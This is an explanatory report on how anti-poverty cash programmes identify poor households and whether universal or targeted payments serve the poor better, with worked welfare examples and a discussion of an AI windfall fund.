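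Accuracy also depends on the share of households a programme pays. In 2018, Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle simulated proxy means tests in eight African countries, selecting first 20% and then 40% of households. Aiken and colleagues plotted those results with others from Togo and five West and Central African countries. The share of the poor identified rose roughly in a straight line with the share of households selected. The test in Bangladesh fell close to that line, so its 48% miss rate is about normal for a programme selecting that share of households.

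Real tests also leave many households without a score. Governments store the scores in registries, and the median registry covers only 21% of a country's households, according to a review cited in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026). Coverage ranges from less than 1% in Belize to more than 99% in Argentina. Interviewing everyone is expensive. Kidd and Athias put the cost of Pakistan's 2009 survey at $60 million and that of Indonesia's 2015 survey at $100 million.

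### Asking the neighbours

Neighbours may know about an illness or a lost job that a list of appliances does not show. But they might favour their friends, or disagree with the government about what poverty is. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) tested these possibilities in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods of about 54 households each.

Researchers assigned each neighbourhood at random to one of three methods. In 209 of them, the government used a proxy means test based on 49 traits. In 214, residents ranked one another at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end labelled "poorest" and the other "most well-off", and drew cards with the households' names in random order. Residents compared each new household with those already on the string until they agreed where it belonged. The remaining 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid, in which residents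 ranked households and officials then applied the proxy means test to those ranked poorest. About 30% of households received a single payment of roughly $3.

Across the experiment, the programme missed 53% of the poor and paid 20% of everyone else. The proxy means test misclassified about 30% of all households, and the community meetings and the hybrid each misclassified about three percentage points more. Among the very poorest households, the meetings did at least as well as the test. They also led to 60% fewer complaints and cost $65 per village, compared with $146 for the test. If the value of residents' time is included, the meetings cost $110 and the test $153.

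Alatas and colleagues found no sign that local leaders captured the money. They restricted half of the meetings to a handful of people chosen by the neighbourhood head, and this did not change the error rates. At a given level of consumption, leaders and their relatives were less likely to be selected by the meetings than by the proxy means test. But the payment was only three dollars. A windfall fund might pay a hundred times as much, and the experiment did not test whether leaders would be as scrupulous with that much money.

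Fatigue caused some of the errors. The meetings lasted about 1.7 hours on average. They were more accurate than the proxy means test for the households ranked early in the evening, but became less accurate as it went on. Much of the remaining difference came from how residents viewed poverty. For example, they ranked widows as poorer than their consumption alone would justify, apparently because widows have less capacity to earn. This counts as an error when poverty is measured by consumption, though the residents might not see it as one.

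Community meetings did much worse in Bangladesh, where they missed 74% of the poorest households, only five points better than a lottery. They also did worse than phone records and the proxy means test when the researchers looked for the poorest people within each neighbourhood, so the fact that each neighbourhood could compare only its own residents does not fully explain the result. Neighbours who gave their opinions privately did somewhat better, missing 69%. Either the group discussion lost some of what individuals knew, or the group cared about things other than consumption. Here too, the meetings favoured widows and widowers.

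### Letting people select themselves

A programme can also be open to everyone but make applying inconvenient. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) gives the example of a trip to a central enrolment site, which better-off households may not think is worth the effort. If the trip takes a day, it costs a labourer $2 in lost earnings and a shopkeeper $15, so a payment of $10 attracts only the labourer.

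In a separate report also called *Targeting the poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues describe a trial of self-selection in 600 Indonesian villages. Self-selection found poorer recipients than a proxy means test did, and cost less to administer. But the method depends on the payment being small. If the fund in the example offered $300, the shopkeeper would make the trip to apply too. The fund could make applying harder, but this would waste more of the labourer's time and keep out people too ill or disabled to travel.

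Public works programmes use the same idea by offering hard work at a low wage. India's rural employment scheme reached 28.6% of rural households in 2012, but Kidd and Athias found that it missed 61% of the poorest fifth. Choosing the same number of households at random would have missed about 71%. Kidd and Athias attribute some of the shortfall to poor administration in parts of India, so the 61% figure does not measure how well the wage alone selects poor people.

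### Predicting consumption from phone records

People with more money tend to use their phones differently, for instance by adding more credit at a time or using more mobile data. To use this information, researchers start with the same kind of consumption survey as for a proxy means test, but link the surveyed households' consumption to their phone records instead of to features such as their roofs. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues obtained consent and used 1,578 statistics about calls, texts, contacts, movements and data use, but not the content of any call. A machine-learning model learned which of these patterns go with low consumption and could then rank other subscribers without anyone visiting them.

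Researchers developed the phone-records method in a 2022 study of Novissi in Togo and a 2023 study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. In Bangladesh, it missed 68% of the poorest households, far more than the proxy means test. In Togo it missed 50%, little better than choosing whole cantons, which missed 52%. The Togo figure may also be too low because it leaves out households whose phone numbers the researchers could not match. The Bangladeshi comparison includes such households and ranks them last for aid.

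Households without phones could be a serious gap in phone-based targeting. In the Bangladeshi sample, they made up 4% of households and were no poorer than the rest, consuming an average of $6.49 a day compared with $6.15 for households with phones. This may not hold in places where fewer people own phones.

The main advantage of phone records is that screening another household costs almost nothing. Aiken and colleagues estimated that a proxy means test would have used about $312,000 of Novissi's $5 million budget, compared with $47,000 for phone records. They also calculated the benefit of each method, giving more weight to an extra dollar when it goes to a poorer household. In Togo, phone records achieved 68.1% of the benefit of perfect information, and the proxy means test 65.7%. In Bangladesh, where a similar budget had to pay for screening only half as many households and phone records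 were less accurate, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% and phone records 45.1%.

In both calculations, the proxy means test has an unusually low total cost of less than $2 per household screened. The median in the published studies that the Afghan research reviewed is $4.00. At that median cost, phone records are the better choice when the programme's whole budget is less than $15 per household screened, based on the Bangladeshi results, or less than $51, based on those from Togo. Of 95 countries with suitable budget data, 10 spend less than $15 and 66 spend more than $51. The fund that sent Country B $12 per resident would have about $60 for a household of five, which is close to the higher threshold. With $100 per resident in Country C, it could easily afford interviews.

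### What an audit of existing programmes found

These comparisons mostly use new data and careful research teams. Kidd and Athias instead studied which households 42 existing schemes and registries in 25 low- and middle-income countries had reached. They used national surveys that recorded each household's living standards and benefits, and subtracted the benefits to estimate how poor the household would have been without them.

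Among schemes that covered a quarter or less of the people they could have served, the share missed ranged from 44% for Brazil's Bolsa Família to 97% for the public works part of Rwanda's Vision 2020 Umurenge Programme (VUP). Kidd and Athias call the results a "mass failure" of poverty targeting. The four universal schemes in the audit missed 1% to 8%.

Much of the difference between Brazil and Rwanda comes from how the audit defines a miss. If a scheme covers 14% of families, its intended recipients are the poorest 14%, but if it covers 2%, they are only the poorest 2%. A payment from the smaller scheme to a household at the fifth percentile therefore counts as an error, even though that household is very poor by any ordinary standard. A lottery also misses a larger share of its intended recipients as it covers fewer families.

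The audit also reports what share of the poorest fifth each scheme missed, which creates another difficulty for small schemes. A programme that covers 2% of households can reach at most a tenth of the poorest fifth, so it misses 90% of them even if every household it covers is in that fifth.

| Scheme | Share covered | Intended recipients missed | Missed by a lottery of the same size | Poorest fifth missed | Poorest fifth missed with perfect selection |
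|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | 14% | 44% | 86% | 51% | 30% |
| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | 7% | 82% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| Rwanda, VUP public works | 2% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 90% |

Bolsa Família missed about half as many poor households as a lottery would have. Rwanda's scheme, which used community selection, was hardly better than a lottery, but even perfect selection would have left most of the poorest fifth unpaid. Guatemala's result is worse in one respect, because its proxy means test did no better than a lottery even though the scheme had more than three times as many places to fill as Rwanda's. The audit shows that some schemes select very badly, but the highest miss rates in it mostly reflect how few households those schemes paid.

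Bolsa Família did well without a proxy means test. Applicants declared their own incomes, which officials could check against government databases only for people with formal jobs. They trusted everyone else. Kidd and Athias think the scheme did well largely because it set a quota for each municipality, which would mean that part of its accuracy came from choosing areas.

### Old data and changing fortunes

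A list of poor households gets less accurate as people lose jobs, recover from illness or have children. World Economic Forum (2016) reported on repeated surveys in which 40% of households were poor in some quarters and above the poverty line in others. A programme that interviewed those households once could have classified them as poor or not poor, depending on the month.

*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used ten years of national surveys from four African countries to measure how quickly proxy means tests go out of date. The average error rate was 42.4% with fresh data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for every year without an update. Governments typically update their data every five to eight years, by which time the error rate would be 51% to 56%.

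A test's household records and its formula can both go out of date. A household may sell its refrigerator after the interview, or refrigerators may become so cheap that owning one no longer indicates much about consumption. Old records did about three times as much damage as old formulas, so re-estimating the formula without new interviews fixes the smaller problem. Given what surveys cost, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock recommend that most programmes update both every one to three years.

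Community rankings may stay accurate longer than proxy means tests. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research in Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test was more accurate than community selection at first, but less accurate after one year. Residents had given weight to characteristics that predicted who would be poor later. This makes the Indonesian villagers' concern for widows look less like an error, at least for a programme that will use the same list for several years.

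Even updated records can miss a sudden fall in income if the traits they record change slowly. World Bank researchers found this when they used housing, assets, education and household size to estimate poverty between surveys. After a shock, consumption can fall sharply while people still live in the same houses, and every type of model they considered failed in a similar way.

Some households are poor year after year, so Kidd and Athias go too far when they conclude from movement in and out of poverty that "the poor" are a fictional group. A proxy means test is better at finding these households than at finding people who have just lost a harvest. A fund meant to help people who are poor throughout their lives may accept a list that changes slowly, but one meant to prevent hunger this month needs to let people apply when their circumstances change.

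### Gaming the formula

When a score decides who gets money, people have a reason to change it. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found evidence of this in Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who was eligible for benefits. After local officials received the formula, unusually many households began to score just below the cutoff.

Bunching of this kind is strong evidence of manipulation because household traits vary gradually, so neighbouring scores should be about equally common. With a cutoff of 47 points, for example, about 1,000 households might be expected to get each score from 45 to 49. If 3,000 score 47 and fewer than expected score just above it, somebody has probably been adjusting answers. The pattern doesn't show whether households lied or officials altered the forms.

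Households could also change how they live, for instance by not buying a television that would cost them a benefit. In one way this would be worse than a false answer, because the family would go without the television. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues found little distortion of this kind in a nationwide experiment in Indonesia. That is compatible with the result on false answers, because someone who knows the formula can change an answer on a form more easily than they can give up a useful possession for an uncertain payment.

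A fund could keep its formula secret, change it often or have different enumerators repeat some interviews. Secrecy makes it harder for an excluded household to learn why it was excluded, and it may not last, as Colombia shows. Phone-based models are harder to understand and so perhaps harder to game, but people could still buy less phone credit or switch to a second SIM card. Aiken and colleagues measured accuracy before anyone could adapt, and say it is not obvious which method people would manipulate most. Their error rates may therefore understate the errors in a permanent programme that pays large sums.

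### Which errors better prediction can remove

More powerful algorithms seem unlikely to remove many errors, because they have improved little on ordinary regression. Combining methods has not helped much either. In Bangladesh, a model that used both phone records and household traits was generally no more accurate than one that used the traits alone.

Better data can help more. Interviewing households missing from a registry gives them a chance of selection, and interviewing people again corrects old records. Questions about things that change quickly, such as recent meals, might detect sudden hardship, but the answers are the hardest to verify.

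Better prediction cannot fix some errors. A programme with money for 2% of households can reach at most a tenth of the poorest fifth, whatever formula it uses. A household's predicted consumption also cannot identify an elderly woman who has no income of her own but lives in a family that is comfortable on average. India's "Below Poverty Line" registry performed badly in the audit, and Kidd and Athias suspect that much of this was due to corruption, which a better formula would not have prevented.

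Some apparent errors may not be real, because researchers judge every method against a consumption survey, and surveys contain mistakes too. If a household that is not poor forgets to mention half of what it ate, the survey records it as poor, and when a method correctly excludes it, the exclusion counts as an error. Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates their error rates, although it should not affect the comparison between methods.

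A fund also has to decide whether to spend money on more accurate data or on more payments. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated this choice with a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households, assuming that an interview costs $13 in PPP terms and a payment is $100. They started from a typical programme, with data on 20% of households and payments for 5%. If the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, this programme was already dividing its money about correctly between interviews and payments, and should expand both together as its budget grew.

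The answer changed when they gave more weight to benefits for poorer households, which is closer to the Priority View. The same programme should then interview more households and pay fewer, and a new programme should spend much of its initial budget on data. Interviews are more useful to a prioritarian fund because it matters which poor households the fund reaches, not only how many. The fund can also limit the damage from mistakes by paying more to households that appear poorer, as Sahoo and colleagues propose, instead of giving everyone below a cutoff the same amount.

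## Paying everyone or paying those who appear poor

A fund that can't tell who is poor could pay everyone in a country the same amount. It would miss almost nobody, but each payment would be smaller than if it paid only people who appear poor. Which approach is better for the poor depends partly on how accurate the test for poverty is, and at least as much on the size of the fund's budget.

### The comparison in Indonesia and Peru

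Hanna and Olken compared universal and targeted payments in Indonesia and Peru, which already ran large cash programmes with proxy means tests. These tests predict a household's consumption from visible traits. Indonesia's Bantuan Langsung Tunai (BLT) paid poor households about $100 over a year to help with higher fuel prices. Peru's Juntos pays mothers about $30 a month if they meet conditions on their children's health and schooling.

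The researchers used surveys from 2010 and 2011 that recorded each household's traits and consumption, so they could see which households a test would have selected for payment and how many of those were actually poor. The intended recipients were the poorest 33% of the Indonesian sample, who lived below 1.5 times the official poverty line, and the poorest 28% of the Peruvian sample, who lived below the official poverty line.

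To reach 80% of its intended recipients, a government would also have to pay between 22% and 31% of the other households, depending on the country. If 30 out of 100 people are poor, it would pay 24 of them and 15 to 22 of the other 70. Reaching the last few poor people is much more expensive.

With a fixed budget, raising the cutoff to reach more people leaves less money for each of them. Hanna and Olken based their budgets on the real programmes, at about $1.83 billion a year in Indonesia and $274 million in Peru. The usual argument that universal payments save on bureaucracy is weak here, because the testing they would avoid cost only 0.8% of the Indonesian budget and 1.7% of the Peruvian one.

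To decide which cutoff was best, they added up everyone's welfare with a standard formula:

*U* = Σ (*y<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>1−*ρ*</sup> / (1 − *ρ*)

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is what household *i* has per person before the payment, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the payment, and *ρ* (rho) is the degree of inequality aversion, with higher values giving more weight to the poorest. If one person has three times as much as another, an extra dollar for the poorer one counts 3 times as much when *ρ* is 1, 27 times as much when it is 3, and 243 times as much when it is 5. When *ρ* is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of *y<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* instead.

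With *ρ* at 3, these were the best schemes:

| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population paid | About 19% | About 18% |
| Intended recipients missed | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| Other people paid | 7.4% | 6.4% |

The best scheme would miss more than half of the people it is for, largely because it pays fewer people than it is meant to reach. A scheme that pays 19% of Indonesians when 33% are intended recipients would miss 42% of them even with perfect information. The test's mistakes add only about 16 percentage points. In Peru, perfect selection would miss 36%. The narrow schemes do well because each recipient gets more than five times as much as a universal payment would provide, and most of the money goes to people who really are poor.

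Hanna and Olken also compared the real programmes with the optimum. BLT paid roughly 34% of the people it was not meant for in 2008, far more than the optimum, while Juntos paid 6.4%, which was close to it. They concluded that even a rather badly targeted programme could do better than a universal one.

### A hundred people and a fixed budget

A smaller example shows when this conclusion holds. Of 100 people, 30 are poor and have 100 each, and the other 70 have 300 each. A fund has 3,000 to give away. It can pay everyone 30, or it can use a test that selects 30 people, 20 of them poor, and pay each person selected 100.

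| | The 30 poor people | The other 70 people |
|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | 100 each | 300 each |
| After paying everyone | 130 each | 330 each |
| After paying 30 people | 20 have 200 and 10 have 100 | 10 have 400 and 60 have 300 |

When *ρ* is 1, the fund adds up the logarithms and prefers the higher total:

- Paying everyone: 30 ln 130 + 70 ln 330 = 551.96
- Paying 30 people: 20 ln 200 + 10 ln 100 + 10 ln 400 + 60 ln 300 = 554.16

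So targeting wins. When *ρ* is 3, the formula reduces to minus one half of the sum of 1/*c*², where *c* is what each person ends up with. Because of the minus sign, the lower sum is now better. Counting in hundreds to keep the numbers readable:

- Paying everyone: 30/1.3² + 70/3.3² = 24.18
- Paying 30 people: 20/2² + 10/1² + 10/4² + 60/3² = 22.29

Targeting wins again. When *ρ* is 5, the sum is of 1/*c*⁴, and the lower one is still better:

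- Paying everyone: 30/1.3⁴ + 70/3.3⁴ = 11.09
- Paying 30 people: 20/2⁴ + 10/1⁴ + 10/4⁴ + 60/3⁴ = 12.03

Universal payment is now better. The ten poor people whom the test missed account for 10 of the 12.03, so almost nothing else affects the result at this level of inequality aversion.

A larger budget has a similar effect. If the fund has 30,000, it can pay everyone 300 or pay the same 30 people 1,000 each. With *ρ* at 3:

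- Paying everyone: 30/4² + 70/6² = 3.82
- Paying 30 people: 20/11² + 10/1² + 10/13² + 60/3² = 16.89

Universal payment does much better, even when *ρ* is 1. But this comparison is unfair to targeting, because no sensible fund would raise some poor people to 1,100 while leaving others at 100. It would widen eligibility as its budget grew. Suppose it relaxed the test until it paid 375 each to 80 people, including all 30 of the poor. The sum would then be 4.65, much closer to the universal result. This is still slightly worse, because the 20 people left out now have less than anyone else, so the fund would do better to include them too.

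### Why the budgets in the study favoured targeting

Hanna and Olken repeated their calculation with *ρ* at 1 and at 5 and got qualitatively similar results, so targeting still did better than paying everyone when *ρ* was 5. Their small budgets probably explain much of the difference from the 100-person example. A universal payment would have been less than $8 per person per year in Indonesia, which had about 240 million people at the time, and less than $10 in Peru.

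If the fund in the example had only 300 to spend, it could pay everyone 3 or pay 30 people 10 each. With *ρ* at 5:

- Paying everyone: 30/1.03⁴ + 70/3.03⁴ = 27.49
- Paying 30 people: 20/1.1⁴ + 10/1⁴ + 10/3.1⁴ + 60/3⁴ = 24.51

Targeting now does better than universal payment, although the test makes the same mistakes as before. A missed person loses little, because universal payment would have given them only 3. The people selected are still poor after they receive 10, so the fund can concentrate its money on them without much loss of value. When payments are tiny compared with incomes, a test beats universal payment at any *ρ* as long as a dollar is worth more, on average, to the people it selects than to the population as a whole.

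Mistakes may also do less harm in practice than in the example, where everyone who is not poor has three times as much as the poor. Klasen and Lange's *Targeting Performance and Poverty Effects of Proxy Means-Tested Transfers* used Bolivian survey data and found that most of the people paid by mistake were close to the poverty line. It also found that narrow targeting reduced poverty the most.

A large windfall would differ greatly from BLT. Under the Windfall Clause, a company earning 2% of world output would owe $224 billion, or about $300 for each resident of low-income countries. That is roughly forty times the universal payment in the Indonesian study, and most people in these countries have less to begin with. Hanna and Olken's result is therefore a good guide for a small fund, but it doesn't settle what one this large should do.

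Universal payment has done better in simulations with larger budgets. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle compared proxy means tests with a basic income in nine African countries, using a budget equal to the poverty gap, and found that the basic income reduced poverty about as much as the tests or nearly as much. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, describes most of these countries as difficult cases, with high poverty, small programmes and weak administration. The two sets of results are compatible because the African simulations had larger budgets and less accurate tests.

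### Paying everyone something and some people more

The fund could also split its budget between the two approaches. In the 100-person example with 3,000 to spend, it could pay everyone 15 and give an extra 50 to each of the 30 people the test selects. The 20 poor people among those selected would end up with 165, and the 10 poor people the test misses would end up with 115.

| Inequality aversion (*ρ*) | Paying everyone | Paying 30 people | Doing some of each | Best choice |
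|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (higher is better) | 551.96 | 554.16 | 553.72 | Paying 30 people |
| 3 (lower is better) | 24.18 | 22.29 | 21.71 | Some of each |
| 5 (lower is better) | 11.09 | 12.03 | 9.08 | Some of each |

The small universal payment prevents the worst outcome for people the test misses, while the fund still makes some use of the test results. This mixture is especially attractive to a fund that cares a lot about the very poorest but has only a moderately accurate test. The test costs as much as before, and having to run it makes the mixture harder to administer than a purely universal payment.

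Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Social Protection in the Developing World*, reached a related conclusion with a theoretical model. In their model, a government can ask people what they earn, make its own inaccurate estimate, or pay everyone. If everyone is equally reluctant to lie, the government should simply ask, and it would not need a universal payment. Everyone would understate their income by a predictable amount, say $50, which the government could add back.

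This stops working when some people lie more readily than others. If half the population understates its income by $50 and the other half by $200, the government can't tell a poorer person who lies less from a better-off person who lies more, and basing payments on the answers rewards those who lie more. The government may then do better to use its own estimates as well, despite their errors, and to pay part of the money to everyone. In the main version of the model, one reason is that the government objects to treating people with the same income differently.

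### Unequal treatment, secrecy and work

Hanna and Olken regard unequal treatment of similar people as the main drawback of targeting. To measure it, they compared each household with others within five percentiles of it in the income distribution and calculated what share got the same result, whether paid or unpaid. When a programme paid about 30% to 40% of the people it was not meant for, as BLT did, similar households got different results about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% of the time in Indonesia.

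A universal payment and a programme that pays nobody both score perfectly on this measure. Very narrow programmes also score well because almost everyone gets nothing. The measure is therefore useful for spotting a problem with programmes of intermediate coverage, but it is a poor guide to which programme is best overall.

Because governments usually keep their formulas secret, a villager who hears from an official that she is not on the list can hardly check whether he is telling the truth. She would know that she was entitled to a universal payment. Publicity can reduce this problem for targeted schemes too. In an Indonesian experiment that Hanna and Olken describe, the government mailed identification cards to households eligible for subsidised rice. Villages where it did so received 26% more of the rice than other villages, and the amount that disappeared on the way fell by 33% to 58%.

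Targeting could discourage work if people expect to lose a payment by earning more. Suppose a payment is $100 and a household's chance of getting it falls from 60% to 40% when its income rises by $200. The household loses $20 in expected payments by earning the extra $200, which is like a 10% tax. With a more accurate test, the chance might fall from 90% to 10%, and the tax would be 40%. More accurate tests could therefore discourage work more. Hanna and Olken say that research still needs to establish how much people respond to this. In seven trials of government cash programmes, they and their co-authors found no systematic evidence that receiving the money made people work less.

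Their study relies on a single survey in each country, so it does not count the errors that build up as data gets older. It also does not account for eligible people who never enrol, a problem universal programmes can also have. And it assumes the budget stays the same however many people the programme pays.

### Whether narrow schemes attract smaller budgets

Many advocates of universal programmes reject the assumption of a fixed budget. They argue that voters will pay more for a programme that benefits them, so the poor may get more money from a universal programme even though they receive a smaller share of its budget.

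*More for the Poor Is Less for the Poor* (Gelbach and Pritchett, 1997) models this formally. A policymaker decides how to split the budget between a universal payment and one for people without taxable income, and then voters choose the tax rate. The poor always want a higher rate because they pay no tax, and the rich prefer a lower one, so middle-income voters decide. These voters want some taxation because they might lose their jobs, and they may also care about the poor.

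The following numbers illustrate how the model works. Half the population earns $1,000 each, a fifth earns $2,000, and the rest are poor and earn $300 that the government can't tax. Poor and middle-income people each have a 10% chance of earning nothing. If middle-income voters are entirely selfish and have logarithmic utility, the model gives these results:

| | All money in universal payments | All money in targeted payments |
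|---|---|---|
| Tax rate that voters choose | 67% | 10% |
| Tax a middle-income worker pays | $667 | $100 |
| Payment the worker gets back while employed | $567 | Nothing |
| Payment to a poor or unemployed person | $567 | $243 |

Under either scheme, the worker gives up $100 while employed. This buys $567 of protection against unemployment under the universal scheme, but only $243 under the targeted one, because the worker gets nothing back while employed. Middle-income voters therefore choose a much lower tax under the targeted scheme, and the poor receive less than half as much as under the universal one.

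In Gelbach and Pritchett's model, a policymaker who took the tax rate as given would target all the money. Voters would then change the rate, leaving the poor as badly off as possible. The best policy in the model is to make every payment universal. Its tax rate of 67% suggests that the numbers should not be taken literally. Gelbach and Pritchett assume that taxes do not make people work less and that voters set the rate for this one programme directly.

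The evidence for such a strong effect is thin. *Does Universality Increase Budgets*, a World Bank essay, reports that by 2019 no country had legislated a permanent, fully tax-funded basic income for everyone. It also describes a study of European tax and benefit systems by David Coady, Devin D'Angelo and Brooks Evans, which found that governments with more targeted systems spent somewhat less, but the poor still received more. Voters sometimes support programmes they don't use, because they might need them later or because they want to help relatives and neighbours.

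Targeting can be popular. In Brazil, mayors seeking re-election did better when there was no publicity about ineligible people receiving a school grant, but voters did not punish them when poor families were left out. However, the essay cites British research that found broader support for the universal health service than for targeted benefits.

In the 100-person example with *ρ* at 3, a universal scheme matches the targeted one once its budget is about 22% larger. Simulations by Klasen and Lange (2016) with data from Bolivia and Indonesia were similarly sensitive to assumptions about how the budget changes with the number of people paid. A fund designer who expected universal payment to increase the budget by a quarter could reasonably choose it for that reason alone.

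Most of this argument does not apply to a fund fixed by contract. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would owe the same amount whoever received the money, so the fund would not shrink if its trustees paid only the people who appeared poorest. Nobody would vote on a tax rate each year to finance it. Voters in rich countries would also get nothing from a fund for Malawi whether it paid every Malawian or only the poor ones, so they would have no self-interested reason to prefer paying everyone.

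Politics could still affect such a fund before the company signs and when it is due to pay. Companies may promise more to a fund with broad appeal, and they may find it easier to break their promise if few influential people would lose out. Governments in poor countries could also refuse to cooperate with a scheme that paid nothing to most of their citizens. These are reasons to make some payments universal, but they are much weaker than the one in the model, where the middle-income voters who lose the payment also set the budget.

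The argument applies more directly to an AI fund that depends on a national tax or an annual vote, since legislators could cut it. Senator Sanders's proposed payments to all Americans would have this kind of protection. The argument could also apply to a fund that started as a company's gift if it later relied on governments for more money.

### Why taxes cannot easily recover the money

A rich country can pay everyone without the rich gaining. Its government can give every adult $1,000 and raise income tax on better-off people by at least $1,000 each, so that only the others gain. It targets the money through the tax system after the payment has gone out, using incomes that employers have already reported.

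Recovering a universal payment through income tax works poorly where few people pay that tax. A government could recover it from only about one worker in eight in Indonesia and one in five in Peru. Everyone else would keep the full amount, so a person in the 70th percentile could gain as much as one in the 5th. Banerjee and colleagues say this is why universal payments are especially expensive compared with targeted ones in developing countries.

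If a scheme relied on income tax, the few people who pay it would have to provide most of the money. Much higher rates might discourage some of the most productive people and firms. Consumption taxes reach more people but are less selective. If a government paid everyone $100 and added 5% to the price of all goods, a person who spent $500 a year would pay back $25, and a person who spent $2,000 would pay back the full $100. The tax would recover some money from better-off people, but it would also take a quarter of the poorer person's payment.

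An AI windfall would remove the need to raise the money from local taxpayers, which would make the most difference in countries too poor to fund a universal scheme themselves. But a foundation cannot tax people. If it paid all 150 million residents of a country where 6% are poor, it would depend on the government to take money back from the other 94%. That money would go into the national budget unless the government had agreed to return it to the foundation.

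## What ending extreme poverty would cost, and how large a windfall it needs

Sahoo and colleagues set a goal of cutting the poverty rate to 1% and estimated what it would cost, rather than asking how best to spend a fixed budget. They studied 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, and estimate that reaching the goal in every country would cost $211 billion a year. A fund that could observe each household's consumption would need only a quarter as much. They put the worldwide cost at $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of gross world product (GWP).

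Their main results use the World Bank's older poverty line of $2.15 a day. The costs are in 2023 dollars at market exchange rates, and they include the payments but not the much smaller cost of running the scheme.

### How the study sets each payment

An ordinary proxy means test pays the same amount to every household that qualifies, but Sahoo and colleagues let the amount vary. They use the same kind of survey to calculate how much to pay households with each combination of traits so that a given budget leaves the least poverty.

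The researchers used between 40 and 420 traits in each country, all of which an official could plausibly check. They left out ethnicity, tribe, religion and caste because basing payments on these raises ethical and political problems, although some governments had used them. To avoid overstating how well their method worked, they calculated the payments from 60% of the households in each survey and measured the results on the other 40%. They also fixed the procedure in advance for every country except Malawi, where they had tried different approaches.

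The sample covers countries that have a good recent survey and either a poverty rate above 10% or more than 1% of the world's extremely poor people. Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan are missing because the researchers could not get reliable currency conversions for them.

### Why closing the gap favours the poorest

The best payments depend on how the fund measures poverty. If *c* is the poverty line, *Y* is what a person consumes, *X* is the household's traits and *t*(*X*) is the payment, the two usual measures after payment are:

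- Poverty rate: the probability that *Y* + *t*(*X*) < *c*
- Poverty gap: the average of max(*c* − *Y* − *t*(*X*), 0)

Suppose the poverty line is $3.00 a day and a village has 100 people in thatched houses and 100 in tin-roofed houses. The people in thatched houses consume between $1.00 and $2.00 a day, spread evenly. The people in tin-roofed houses consume between $2.50 and $3.50, and half of them are poor. The fund can observe roofs but not consumption, and it has $50 a day to give out.

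Giving 50 cents to everyone under a tin roof lifts all 50 poor people there to the poverty line. Giving the same amount to everyone in a thatched house lifts nobody to the line, because even the best-off person there reaches only $2.50. A fund that aims for the lowest poverty rate therefore pays the people under tin roofs, half of whom were never poor, and gives nothing to the people in thatched houses, who are all worse off.

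A fund that aims to shrink the poverty gap as much as possible does the opposite and gives to the thatched houses. Every cent given there reduces somebody's shortfall, so $50 closes $50 of the gap. The same $50 given to the tin-roofed houses would close only $12.50, because the rest would go to people above the poverty line or push poor people past it.

An extra cent closes a cent of the gap if the recipient is still poor and nothing otherwise. The fund should therefore give each extra cent to whichever group has the largest share of people still below the line. In the village, this produces the following payments as the budget grows:

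| Daily budget | Payment per person, thatched | Payment per person, tin | Still poor, thatched | Still poor, tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 100% | 50% |
| $50 | $0.50 | $0 | 100% | 50% |
| $150 | $1.50 | $0 | 50% | 50% |
| $230 | $1.90 | $0.40 | 10% | 10% |
| $250 | $2.00 | $0.50 | 0% | 0% |

Sahoo and colleagues prove that the best payments always have this form:

*t*(*x*) = max(*c* − *q<sub>λ</sub>*(*x*), 0)

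Here *λ* (lambda) is a share of people, and *q<sub>λ</sub>*(*x*) is the consumption level that this share of people with traits *x* fall below. With a budget of $230, *λ* is 10%. The poorest tenth of people in thatched houses consume less than $1.10, so everyone there gets $3.00 − $1.10 = $1.90. The fund lowers *λ* until it has spent its budget. Every group that receives money then has a poverty rate of *λ*, and every other group has a rate of *λ* or lower. Closing the gap therefore also makes the poverty rate of the worst-affected group as low as the budget allows.

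Sahoo and colleagues call a payment rule "weakly equitable" if, whenever the budget grows, a group that is at least as badly off as another gets at least as large an increase. The comparison includes payments already made and must hold at every point in the distribution. "Weakly" allows equal increases, such as those the two groups in the village get once the budget passes $150. A rule that pays the group with tin roofs first is not weakly equitable.

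They prove two theorems about this, for traits that leave some doubt about what a household consumes. If a poverty measure is not convex, there is some population for which the cheapest way of reducing it is not weakly equitable. Convexity here means that an extra dollar never counts for more when it goes to someone better off. The poverty rate fails this condition because a dollar can lift someone 90 cents below the line out of poverty, but not someone far below it. The poverty gap always produces weakly equitable payments, and so do measures that square each person's shortfall to give deep poverty more weight.

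The guarantee covers groups of people who look alike to an official, so it doesn't protect a destitute person whose house looks comfortable. But it seems to add no cost. In the surveys, payments designed to close the gap also reduced the poverty rate slightly more cheaply than payments designed to reduce the rate. This is possible because minimising the rate requires a precise estimate of how many people in each group are just below the line, which is hard to get from a survey of a few thousand households.

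### The price of missing information

Sahoo and colleagues published an earlier version in December 2025, which covered 23 countries that are home to half of the world's extremely poor people. The table compares it with the September 2026 version. Some of the amounts are calculated from percentages that they report.

| How the fund pays | 23 countries | 34 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Each household's exact shortfall, with perfect information | $31 billion | $52 billion |
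| Flexible amounts based on traits | $170 billion | $211 billion |
| One amount for every household selected | $243 billion | $293 billion |
| The same amount for everyone in a country, no larger than needed | $327 billion | $370 billion |
| The full $2.15 a day for everyone | $895 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The three middle rows leave 1% of people in each country poor, while the last row leaves nobody poor.

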